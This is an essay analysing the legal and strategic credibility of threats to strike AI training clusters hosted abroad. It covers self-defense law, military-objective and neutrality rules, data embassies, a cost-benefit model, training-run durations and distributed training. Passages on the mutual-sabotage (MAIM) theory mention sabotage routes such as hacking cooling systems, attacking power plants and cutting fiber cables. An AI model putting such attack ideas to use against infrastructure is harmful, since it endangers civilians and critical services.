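Some governments claim a right to use force inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop an armed group there. Tsagourias notes that many states, including the United States, Canada, Turkey, Australia and Germany, have relied on this doctrine openly or by implication, for example when they attacked the Islamic State group in Syria. But he considers the law unsettled, and nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable" or said how much evidence a state needs. Mexico has rejected the doctrine, and Tsagourias also cites statements by Brazil, China and others as signs of disagreement.

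The United States might be more tempted than China to invoke the doctrine. Malaysia has no law yet that lets its government monitor what data centers are computing, so American officials could argue that Malaysia is unable to stop a dangerous run. China would find it awkward to make the same argument about the United Arab Emirates, given China's own statements and the obvious strength of the Emirati state.

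The argument lacks an essential element in both countries, an armed attack, because a company that is training a model hasn't attacked anyone. Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, describe the doctrine as applying only after the group has carried out an armed attack. Tsagourias would give states a broader right of self-defense against private groups, but he too requires an armed attack.

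Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Qatar in September 2025 shows how far a state may try to stretch the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026) argue in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* that Qatar could hardly be called unable, since it fully controlled its territory. Qatar was hosting the officials as a mediator, and they warn that treating mediation as "harboring" would expose many more states to attack. If other governments accepted Israel's reasoning, a state threatening force could more easily accuse the Emirates of harboring a dangerous AI company. But unlike Israel, which could point to an armed attack by Hamas, that state could not point to one by OpenAI.

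### Is the home state attacked too?

The best legal guide to American-owned property abroad comes from the Tanker War of the 1980s, when the United States put Kuwaiti tankers under its flag. Iran later sued the United States for destroying Iranian oil platforms. The United States answered that it had acted in self-defense after a series of attacks on shipping, and it listed among the ships attacked the Texaco Caribbean, an American-owned tanker that struck a mine in August 1987.

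In Oil Platforms, the International Court of Justice (2003) found that an attack on the tanker Texaco Caribbean, "whatever its ownership," was not in itself an attack on the United States because the ship was not flying an American flag. The Sea Isle City did fly the flag, but the United States couldn't prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit it. The court added that a missile launched from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular ship. Even taken together, and assuming that Iran was responsible for all of them, the incidents didn't seem to the court to amount to an armed attack on the United States.

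A data center in Abu Dhabi has no flag and stands on Emirati land, so the American claim to it looks even weaker than the claim to the Texaco Caribbean. If China bombed the center, the Emirates would plainly be the victim.

Washington would have one argument it lacked in 1987, because Iran said publicly in 2026 that it had aimed at Amazon's data centers, whereas the court found no proof that whoever laid the mines had meant to hit American ships. Iran's stated reason, however, was that the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, not that Amazon was American. The words "in itself" leave some room to argue that a deliberate campaign against American companies is an attack on the United States. The court has not decided that question, and the campaign would still have to be grave enough to count as an armed attack.

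The United States could more easily justify defending the Emirates at their request. International law allows collective self-defense, but only if the country under attack considers itself a victim and asks for help. Emirati leaders who wanted to avoid a wider war could decline to ask. Washington would then have to rely on the weaker claim that China had attacked the United States by bombing a building that an American company rented. Harding's proposal to treat attacks on critical companies' assets as attacks on the United States would not strengthen that claim, because a state can't expand its right of self-defense by declaration.

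Stationing soldiers beside a computing cluster would change the legal position more than ownership does. A serious attack on a country's armed forces abroad can count as an attack on that country. If a missile killed American interceptor crews beside the cluster, the United States could claim self-defense on its own behalf.

### What ownership does bring

Ownership matters more for compensation, though not by much. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) compares Amazon's position in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, where Iran hit its data centers. A 1999 investment treaty between the United States and Bahrain protects American investors, though Bahrain doesn't have to pay for damage that Iran caused. But if Bahrain compensates Bahraini or other foreign companies for war losses, it has to treat Amazon equally. The United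 States has no such treaty with the Emirates.

The Bahraini treaty could matter more if Bahrain gave in to the threat, because it requires Bahrain to pay if its own authorities requisition an American investment in a war or national emergency. Bahrain might therefore owe an American company money if it seized the company's servers to satisfy whoever made the threat, but it could argue that merely ordering a pause was not a requisition. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to rely on its contracts and Emirati law.

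### What is a military objective?

The law of armed conflict governs what the two sides may attack once fighting begins. The same rules apply to both sides, so a target can be lawful even for a state that started the war illegally, and self-defense does not excuse war crimes. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, concludes that Iran's bombardment started armed conflicts with the Emirates and Bahrain. A surprise missile strike on Abu Dhabi would probably start one too, and the attacker would then have to justify both going to war and choosing that target.

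An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For data centers, the important criteria are use (what the site is doing now) and purpose (what it will do later). This table applies the test to wartime situations. The last row is an inference from Just Security's reasoning.

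| What the site is doing | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving banks and delivery apps | No | No | Civilian |
| Running intelligence or targeting software for an army in the war | Yes | Yes | Military objective |
| Adapting a language model for that army's operations | Yes | Yes | Military objective |
| Serving civilians, having earlier trained a model the army now uses | No | No | Civilian |
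| Training a general commercial model with no settled military use | Speculative | Speculative | Civilian |

Having trained a military model in the past doesn't make a data center a lawful target, because destroying the site would no longer affect the model. The Intercept gave the example of an Amazon data center in Indiana, where about 500,000 chips helped build Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the Iran war. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that the site's status depends on how it is being used when the bomb hits. If it were training the model for military work at that moment, such as classifying objects, it could be a lawful target.

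A frontier training run is difficult to classify because the resulting model is useful for almost everything. An enemy could argue that the best American models usually reach the Pentagon, so supporting the military is part of the run's purpose. Just Security sets a stricter standard, under which future military use must be almost certain. It cites a standard manual on air and missile warfare, which requires a contribution that is "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative." A contract to deliver the model being trained to American forces during the war might meet this standard, but a general expectation that they would eventually buy something like it should not.

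The fear that a developer will lose control of its model fits the test for a military objective even less well. A badly run chemical plant doesn't become a military objective because it might explode. An enemy that wanted to stop a training run for safety reasons would have to show that the run was also helping the American war effort.

### Contracts, doubt and backup copies

An attacker has to show that a particular site serves military operations, not just that its owner has a military contract. Microsoft reserves certain data centers in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. Kalpouzos considers data centers lawful targets if they support the Pentagon's warfighting cloud, so some of the clearest lawful targets are in the United States. An attack on an engineering office in Tel Aviv or a bank in Dubai is much harder to justify.

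The same reasoning may apply to threats made during a war. Hood and Cormier describe the ICJ's approach, under which a wartime threat is legal only if carrying it out would be legal. Iran's ultimatum to 18 companies, including Tesla and JPMorgan, would very likely fail this test because it threatened their regional sites without showing that each was in military use. But Hood and Cormier find little agreement that the ICJ's approach is correct.

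Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that private ownership doesn't protect a site either if the military is using it. But the attacker has to do everything feasible to verify that use before striking, and should presume that the site is civilian if doubt remains. Verification is difficult with cloud computing because companies move work between buildings and outsiders can't see where it goes. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that providers themselves often can't tell what a data center supports.

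Just Security concludes that Iran's March strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* calls the strikes likely war crimes. Iran's legal case was probably even weaker in July, because destroying data centers that had been out of service for months would be unlikely to give it a definite military advantage.

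*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that an attacker should assess the military advantage of destroying a site without regard to backups elsewhere. Just Security agrees that a backup doesn't remove the advantage, but says it reduces the advantage that the attacker weighs against civilian harm. Under Just Security's approach, a developer that kept copies of its partly trained model in several countries would strengthen its legal protection as well as its ability to resume training.

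### Do the civilian servers count?

Suppose a data center has 1,000 servers, of which 50 process military intelligence and 950 hold bank and hospital records. On the prevailing view, the whole building is a military objective. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to limit any civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the 950 civilian servers counts as civilian harm.

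The United States and Israel would not count damage to the building's other servers as civilian harm, because a missile can't destroy one part of the building and spare the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to any servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. It would also expect the attacker to consider a cyberattack on the 50 military servers, or a strike on only the part of the building that holds them. All three would count harm to people in the building, damage to neighboring buildings, and foreseeable deaths if hospitals lost their records. They would not count inconveniences such as being unable to check a bank balance.

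Moffet and Travers are stricter than either. They think a missile attack on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate, because it can't separate military data from civilian data. This is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that military use makes the whole building a target. They also want states to keep military computing physically apart from civilian computing, which Just Security and Buzatu both recommend where feasible. South Korea already has a separate defense data center.

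This dispute matters more for Amazon's cloud than for a frontier cluster. A cluster that one company rents for one training run has few bystanders' servers in it, so the rule against excessive harm may give it little protection if it is a military objective, especially in a desert. An attacker may not target a civilian cluster at all, however few people would die. Building far from cities, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise, would therefore save lives but would not make such an attack legal.

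### Neutral hosts

If the United States and China went to war while the Pentagon was using a data center in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates stayed out, the law of neutrality would cover the Emirates. The main neutrality treaty for land warfare, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral country must not let either side set up military communications stations there, or use stations that side built before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public.

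The rule for ordinary private equipment is more lenient. Under Article 8, a neutral country doesn't have to stop the warring sides from using telegraph cables, telephone cables or radio equipment owned by the country itself, companies or private individuals. Under Article 9, any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides.

By analogy, the Emirates could let the Pentagon rent capacity from a commercial cloud open to other customers, but would have to close a data center that American forces had built for themselves. A private cluster used only by the Pentagon would fall between these two cases. The analogy is weaker for training than for sending messages, because a training cluster produces something new rather than just carrying information as a telegraph cable does.

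Equal treatment could be a serious problem for the Emirates. Their agreement with Washington limits who can use the campus. If they turned away the Chinese military while the Pentagon rented computing nearby, Beijing could accuse them of breaking Article 9. The Emirates could answer that the restriction came from American export rules, but they agreed to enforce it.

Neutral territory is also off limits for cyber operations by the warring sides, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. A Chinese cyberattack on the cluster could violate Emirati neutrality just as a missile strike would. UNIDIR warns that armies that spread their computing across neutral countries may give their enemies a reason to strike far from the battlefield.

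Neutrality offers the host less certainty than the 1907 text suggests. Tang (2026) reports in *Mandatory Neutrality Law* that some lawyers doubt states still have a duty to be neutral, either because the UN Charter replaced the old system or because states have stopped following it. In March 2026 the Emirates insisted that they were not a party to the war, but Iran still bombed them.

Property isn't neutral just because its owner comes from a neutral country. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the US Navy cut telegraph cables around Cuba, then Spanish territory, that belonged to a company from neutral Britain. Abuwasel notes that the company's agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages. A tribunal considered where the cables were and whom they served, and refused the company compensation. By the same logic, an American company's civilian data center in a neutral country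 should have the protection of neutral territory.

### Data embassies

A host state can give foreign data some of the legal protection of an embassy. The best-known example is Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center there, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of it without permission. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would offer foreign governments similar arrangements and let some private customers' data remain under foreign law.

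These agreements bind the host and guest states, but not a third country that might attack. The building remains on the host's territory, as an ordinary embassy does. An attack on the building might strengthen the guest state's claim to be a victim, though lawyers disagree about whether an attack on an embassy is an attack on the state it represents. Iran claimed self-defense in April 2024 after a strike on its consular building in Damascus, but that strike had also killed senior Iranian officers. The guest state's claim would be weaker if the building held a private company's training run rather than the government's own records.

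A data embassy could make it harder for the host to satisfy a threatener. If the Emirates promised not to enter an American section of the campus, they could not lawfully inspect the servers there without American consent, and cutting off the power might also break the agreement. A threatener that wanted the run stopped legally would have to take its demand to the US government.

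## Does dispersed ownership make the threat hard to believe?

A government that believes a training run endangers its survival may be willing to break the law to stop it. Whether others believe its threat depends less on whether an attack would be legal than on what it would achieve and what consequences the government would face. In the Abu Dhabi example, a missile strike on the cluster would hurt the American tenant, the Emirati landlord and a Japanese investor, so a rival might expect more trouble from attacking it than from attacking a data center with one owner.

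Dispersion can mean three things. Ownership is dispersed if companies from several countries have money or equipment in a cluster. Location is dispersed if a developer uses clusters in several countries. Work is dispersed if the developer can continue a training run after losing a site. A project can have one of these without the others. Stargate UAE has backers from three countries but would be in one place. A company with ten data centers in Texas would have one owner and one host country but could move its work easily.

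### A simple test

Let V be the value to the threatener of stopping a project completely, and r the share of the project's work that the developer could resume elsewhere in time to matter. The threatener gains (1 − r)V from a strike. Striking is worthwhile for it if this gain exceeds the expected harm, including retaliation, lost trade and the chance of a wider war. The numbers below are only an illustration.

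Suppose V is 100 and the developer could resume a fifth of its work elsewhere, so r is 0.2 and the attacker gains 80 from a strike. Attacking the rival's own soil might bring losses of 120, mainly because a nuclear power would probably hit back, while attacking a site that the rival's company rents in a third country might bring losses of 70.

| Share of work that can resume elsewhere (r) | Gain from a strike | Strike on the rival's soil (cost 120) | Strike on a foreign site (cost 70) |
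|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | Does not pay | Pays |
| 0.3 | 70 | Does not pay | Breaks even |
| 0.75 | 25 | Does not pay | Does not pay |

In this example, a threat against a cluster is easier to believe when the cluster is abroad, because attacking it there has smaller downsides for the attacker and the same benefits. The threat is harder to believe if the developer can move its work. Once the developer can resume just 30 percent of its work elsewhere, striking the foreign site is no longer worthwhile.

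A public ultimatum gives the threatener more reason to strike, because backing down would damage its reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "tying hands," in which a government makes a promise that it would suffer for breaking. The paper applies this to American promises not to use AI against rivals, but threats can work the same way. If backing down would do 20 units of damage to the threatener's reputation, it should strike the foreign site for any gain above 50. The developer would then have to be able to move half its work, rather than 30 percent, before the strike stopped being worthwhile.

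The developer also doesn't know how large V is. When r is 0.75, a threatener with a V of 100 is bluffing about the foreign site, but one with a V of 300 would gain 75 and carry out the threat. A developer that can't tell which one it faces may give in to a bluff.

### Several owners, several governments

Suppose that companies from five countries own parts of a cluster, and that each of their governments has an independent 20 percent chance of retaliating for an attack. The chance that none of them retaliates is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 67 percent. If the attacker would lose 30 units from retaliation, its expected loss is about 20 units, compared with 6 for a single owner. Adding the extra 14 units to the 70 it would lose by striking the foreign site would rule out the strike even if the developer could move only a fifth of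 its work.

But each government's chance of retaliating may fall below 20 percent as more owners join, because each has a smaller stake and can hope that another will take the risk. If the chance fell to 4 percent each, at least one of five governments would be slightly less likely to retaliate than a single government with a 20 percent chance.

Their decisions are unlikely to be independent either. Japan, whose constitution tightly restricts the use of force, will not attack China over SoftBank's investment, and it would probably wait for Washington before imposing serious sanctions. If the other governments all wait for Washington, only Washington's 20 percent counts, and American promises to defend sites abroad are vague.

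A site can also involve many companies but few governments. The six main companies at Stargate UAE have only three governments behind them, because OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are all American. If each government had the same independent 20 percent chance of retaliating, the risk that at least one of them would retaliate would be 49 percent.

The threatener's own interests in the host country may matter more, because a strike would endanger them however the owners' governments responded. China is the Emirates' largest trading partner, and many Chinese companies work there, so a Chinese strike on Abu Dhabi would put that business at risk. The United States has a similar problem in Malaysia, where American technology companies have built their own data centers and would need the host's goodwill after a strike on a Chinese tenant.

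But trade does not reliably prevent an attack. The Emirates were among Iran's most important trading partners before 2026, and Iran attacked them anyway. It reportedly left Chinese data centers in the Gulf alone, so ownership seems to have affected which buildings Iran hit more than whether it attacked the country.

Private ownership might also make an attack less attractive if the threatener saw the company as separate from its government. Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt that China would. They cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though it belongs to a private firm, Google's parent company, and is based in London.

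### Israel's attack on a French-built reactor

Foreign stakes did not stop Israel from destroying Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a preventive attack in 1981. France had sold Iraq the reactor and was helping to build it near Baghdad, with French and Italian technicians on the site. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli diplomats tried to persuade France to stop helping, much as a government today might press Nvidia or Washington to withhold chips. In April 1979 saboteurs, widely assumed to be Israeli, damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment near Toulon, but this only delayed the project.

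Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. France's involvement had influenced the date. Prime Minister Menachem Begin planned the raid for May 10, the day of France's presidential election, but postponed it after the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, urged him to wait. Peres thought that François Mitterrand, who won the election, might offer another way to stop the project. Israel later said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign technicians to be off work.

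Begin could wait only so long, because the Israeli government said the reactor would soon be running and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The foreign stakes moved the attack by a few weeks and to a particular day of the week, but they didn't stop it. France condemned the raid but did not retaliate. The United States joined a unanimous condemnation in the UN Security Council and briefly held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

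The case is weaker evidence about an American company's cluster. France lost a contract and a citizen but little property, because Iraq owned the reactor, and France had no commitment to defend Iraq. Studying only attacks that took place can also mislead, because if foreign stakes have persuaded other governments not to attack, those decisions are much harder to find in the historical record.

Osirak also shows that r can be hard to estimate. After the strike, Iraq began a larger, secret program to enrich uranium, which didn't depend on a French reactor. The strike must have looked close to final, because Iraq couldn't move the half-built reactor and nobody rebuilt it. Historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or led Saddam Hussein to pursue one more seriously.

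An attack on a training run has to come before the model is finished, because after that the developer can copy it elsewhere. A state that wanted to postpone its attack for diplomatic reasons, as Begin did, might have very little time.

### How long does a training run take?

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that training a leading model takes less computing than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some models that advanced the frontier, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

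backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more.

A rough estimate of how long 10^26 operations would take on a 200-megawatt cluster, the size of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase, needs three assumptions:

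- Each chip uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the site can run 80,000 chips.
- Each chip is a GB300, which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training.
- The chips average 40 percent of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The cluster would then perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks. With 3 kilowatts per chip and 30 percent of full speed, it would need a little over three weeks. The table applies the first estimate to two smaller groups of chips: the 35,000 that G42 received permission to buy in 2025, and the 2,300 that a Shanghai company arranged to use in Indonesia. It uses the same assumed speed for every chip.

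| Operations | 80,000 chips (200 megawatts) | 35,000 chips | 2,300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.4 days | 3.3 days | 50 days |
| 10^26 | 14 days | 33 days | 1.4 years |
| 10^27 | 145 days | 11 months | 14 years |

The Modern War Institute estimates that a single frontier training run could need up to a gigawatt, which looks high for many recent models. The Emirates plan to spread out their later data centers, but this would limit frontier training less than it might seem, since one 200-megawatt site could be enough for a run.

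Two weeks leaves little time for coercion. The threatening state's intelligence services would have to notice the training run and work out its purpose. Its leaders would then have to decide what to do, issue a demand and give the developer time to comply. If they demanded a halt by the end of the month, the model might be finished before the deadline. A strike on the tenth day would destroy at most ten days of computing, and less if the developer had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere.

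A standing limit on the size of training runs avoids some of these problems but is hard to set. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. A state that set its limit at 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If it chose 10^25, a 200-megawatt cluster could pass the limit in a day and a half.

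A threat against the cluster would be more believable than a threat against a particular run. A developer also uses its chips for experiments and later models, and McCandlish stressed that computing remains an important basis for AI research. Destroying 80,000 chips would slow all of that work, perhaps for months. But the threatener would then have to justify bombing a data center for its general usefulness, which many other data centers share.

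### Moving the work

The developer could move a model out of Abu Dhabi much faster than it could move the chips. A partly trained model with a trillion weights, plus the extra numbers that training requires, might take up 15 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second would carry in 20 minutes. The same connection would carry the 80 terabytes of training data that four engineers once flew to Malaysia in suitcases in less than two hours.

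The developer's difficulty would be finding somewhere to continue, because it would need tens of thousands of free chips or would have to take them from customers and other research. OpenAI could probably find replacements in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the computing in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. That makes r high for an American tenant in Abu Dhabi, so a Chinese threat to stop its work by bombing the site would be hard to believe, even though bombing the Emirates would be less dangerous than bombing Texas.

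A Chinese tenant in Malaysia would have fewer alternatives, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 chips could finish 10^26 operations in about a month under the assumptions above. The 7,000 chips it was considering in Indonesia would need five and a half months. Unless ByteDance had enough suitable chips in China, losing the Malaysian site could delay it considerably, which would make an American threat more believable in this respect. But Washington can also restrict chips and cloud services without using force, and Malaysia might reasonably doubt that Washington would attack before trying that.

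Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise the same problem for MAIM in general. They argue that a state could rebuild destroyed data centers, move its training or put important facilities underground, and that it might deter the attack by threatening to escalate. An attacker has less reason to fear escalation if the data center is abroad, in Abu Dhabi rather than Texas, but the company can more easily move the work if it still has most of its computing at home.

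Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. One campus in the Emirates is a much easier target, but attacking it might accomplish little if the hundreds of targets in the United States remained intact.

Delaney considers the opposite possibility, that developers can't disperse fast enough. He argues that AI computing is still very centralized, and that the time and money needed to protect it might let China catch up. This argument was stronger when a frontier training run seemed to require one of the world's largest clusters, but it still applies to a developer whose other clusters are already full.

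### Training at several sites at once

A developer that had already split a training run among several sites wouldn't have to move it. Splitting a run is difficult with ordinary training because all the chips have to combine their results before any can take the next step. One slow or broken group holds up the others, and long distances slow the exchange.

Google researchers have developed DiLoCo, a family of methods that reduces this dependence. Several groups of chips, called learners, each keep a full copy of the model and train it on different data. They combine their changes only occasionally, so they need much less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for learners to wait for one another. A central program collects changes to one piece of the model at a time, merges those that have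 arrived and sends the result back. If a learner disappears, the program leaves it out and the others continue.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight learners. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. In one comparison, a 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the divided system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary system that could shrink to work around broken chips.

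They also added learners during a run, which is close to what a developer would do after losing a site. Going from 4 learners to 16 whenever extra chips were available cut training time by 38 percent without making the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't require all the groups to have exactly the same weights, which makes training more robust when connections fail.

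These experiments were much smaller than a frontier run. By a common rule of thumb, training the 5-billion-weight model on a trillion pieces of text took about 3 × 10^22 operations, or one three-thousandth of 10^26. The tests used thousands of real chips, and the million-chip results came from simulated failures. However, Google reported in 2023 that it had trained a larger model, the first Gemini Ultra, in several data centers connected by its own fast network.

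Suppose a developer divided a run equally among eight sites in eight countries. Each site would have a full copy of the model, so destroying one would remove an eighth of the computing but none of the finished work. In the earlier test, r would be 0.875 and the gain 12.5, far below the cost of 70. The attacker would have to destroy six sites to gain more than 70, and attacking six countries would cost much more than attacking one.

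A divided run has more connections to protect, though. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's power supply. With methods like those of Douillard and colleagues, one cut cable wouldn't stop the whole run, but repeated cuts could still slow it. A developer that rented space in eight countries would also need chips, export approvals and electricity in each, which is a lot of work to guard against an attack it doesn't expect.

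### How much does the threatener fear the model?

The analysis so far assumes a V of 100. If a government thought the project would let a rival dominate it completely, V might be 500. A strike would then gain 125 even if the developer could resume three-quarters of its work, which is more than the cost of 120 for attacking the rival's own soil. A government that was frightened enough could therefore make a believable threat against almost any important cluster.

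Researchers disagree sharply about how likely such fear is to cause a war. Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the debate and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's analysis: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of a preventive attack, its cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond roughly to V, 1 − r and the costs in the test. The fourth helps explain Iran's attacks in 2026, since Iran was already at war.

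Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, a United States that already had AGI might make a more believable threat against a Chinese training run in Malaysia than China could make against an American one in Abu Dhabi. That would fit the difference in how easily the two developers could move, but it would not make either attack likely.

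The leaders of the threatening state may not take the danger seriously enough to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They might still risk nuclear war if they could see that a rival's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leaders could be confident enough to attack, because they would have to know both that the rival was about to dominate them and that the attack would prevent it.

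Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields. In that case, an attacker would gain little by stopping any single training run. If a project consisted of ten equally important runs, stopping one might be worth 10 units, less than the attacker would lose by striking even a foreign site. A company with several small clusters could make each step look even smaller.

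In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that believing superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage is a reason to race for it, but also increases the risk of a war between great powers. When an American company tells investors that its next model will change the balance of power, the Chinese government hears the claim too, which makes it harder to count on China to stay calm if it is the one threatening force.

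### Why a threat may not need a missile

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defends MAIM's premise that frontier data centers are too large to protect easily. Anthropic's figures weaken this argument but don't refute it. A 200-megawatt data center is still an enormous building that a satellite can find, but far more companies and countries can build one than can build a gigawatt cluster.

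Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because it can push a developer toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. The Emirates already plan to pay for interceptors, though because of a different threat. By this standard, China would have to make the danger serious enough to affect where and how OpenAI trained its models, but it would not have to convince the company that it would certainly bomb Abu Dhabi.

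They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could tell who was responsible. This matters most for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could hack a data center's cooling systems or attack a nearby power plant. If a hidden cyberattack cost the attacker only 10 units, it would be worthwhile even if the developer could resume three-quarters of its work, leaving a gain of 25.

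Dispersed ownership gives little protection against this kind of attack. Five governments may each be willing to retaliate, but none can if they don't know whom to punish. An attacker could still misjudge the risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. And a company that can survive losing a whole site can probably also survive a cooling failure.

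One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, accepted that the theory might need additional support if AI came to depend less on centralized computing. States that valued their mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralized. Such an agreement would restrict where private companies could build and require the cooperation of every country with enough chips for a frontier training run.

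Without an agreement, companies' actions would also be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardened its project and ignored demands for negotiation would confirm its "belligerent intentions." But a company may open data centers in several countries to get cheap electricity or to be near its customers. Those data centers would make a threat against any one of them less believable, even if the company had never considered the risk of an attack.
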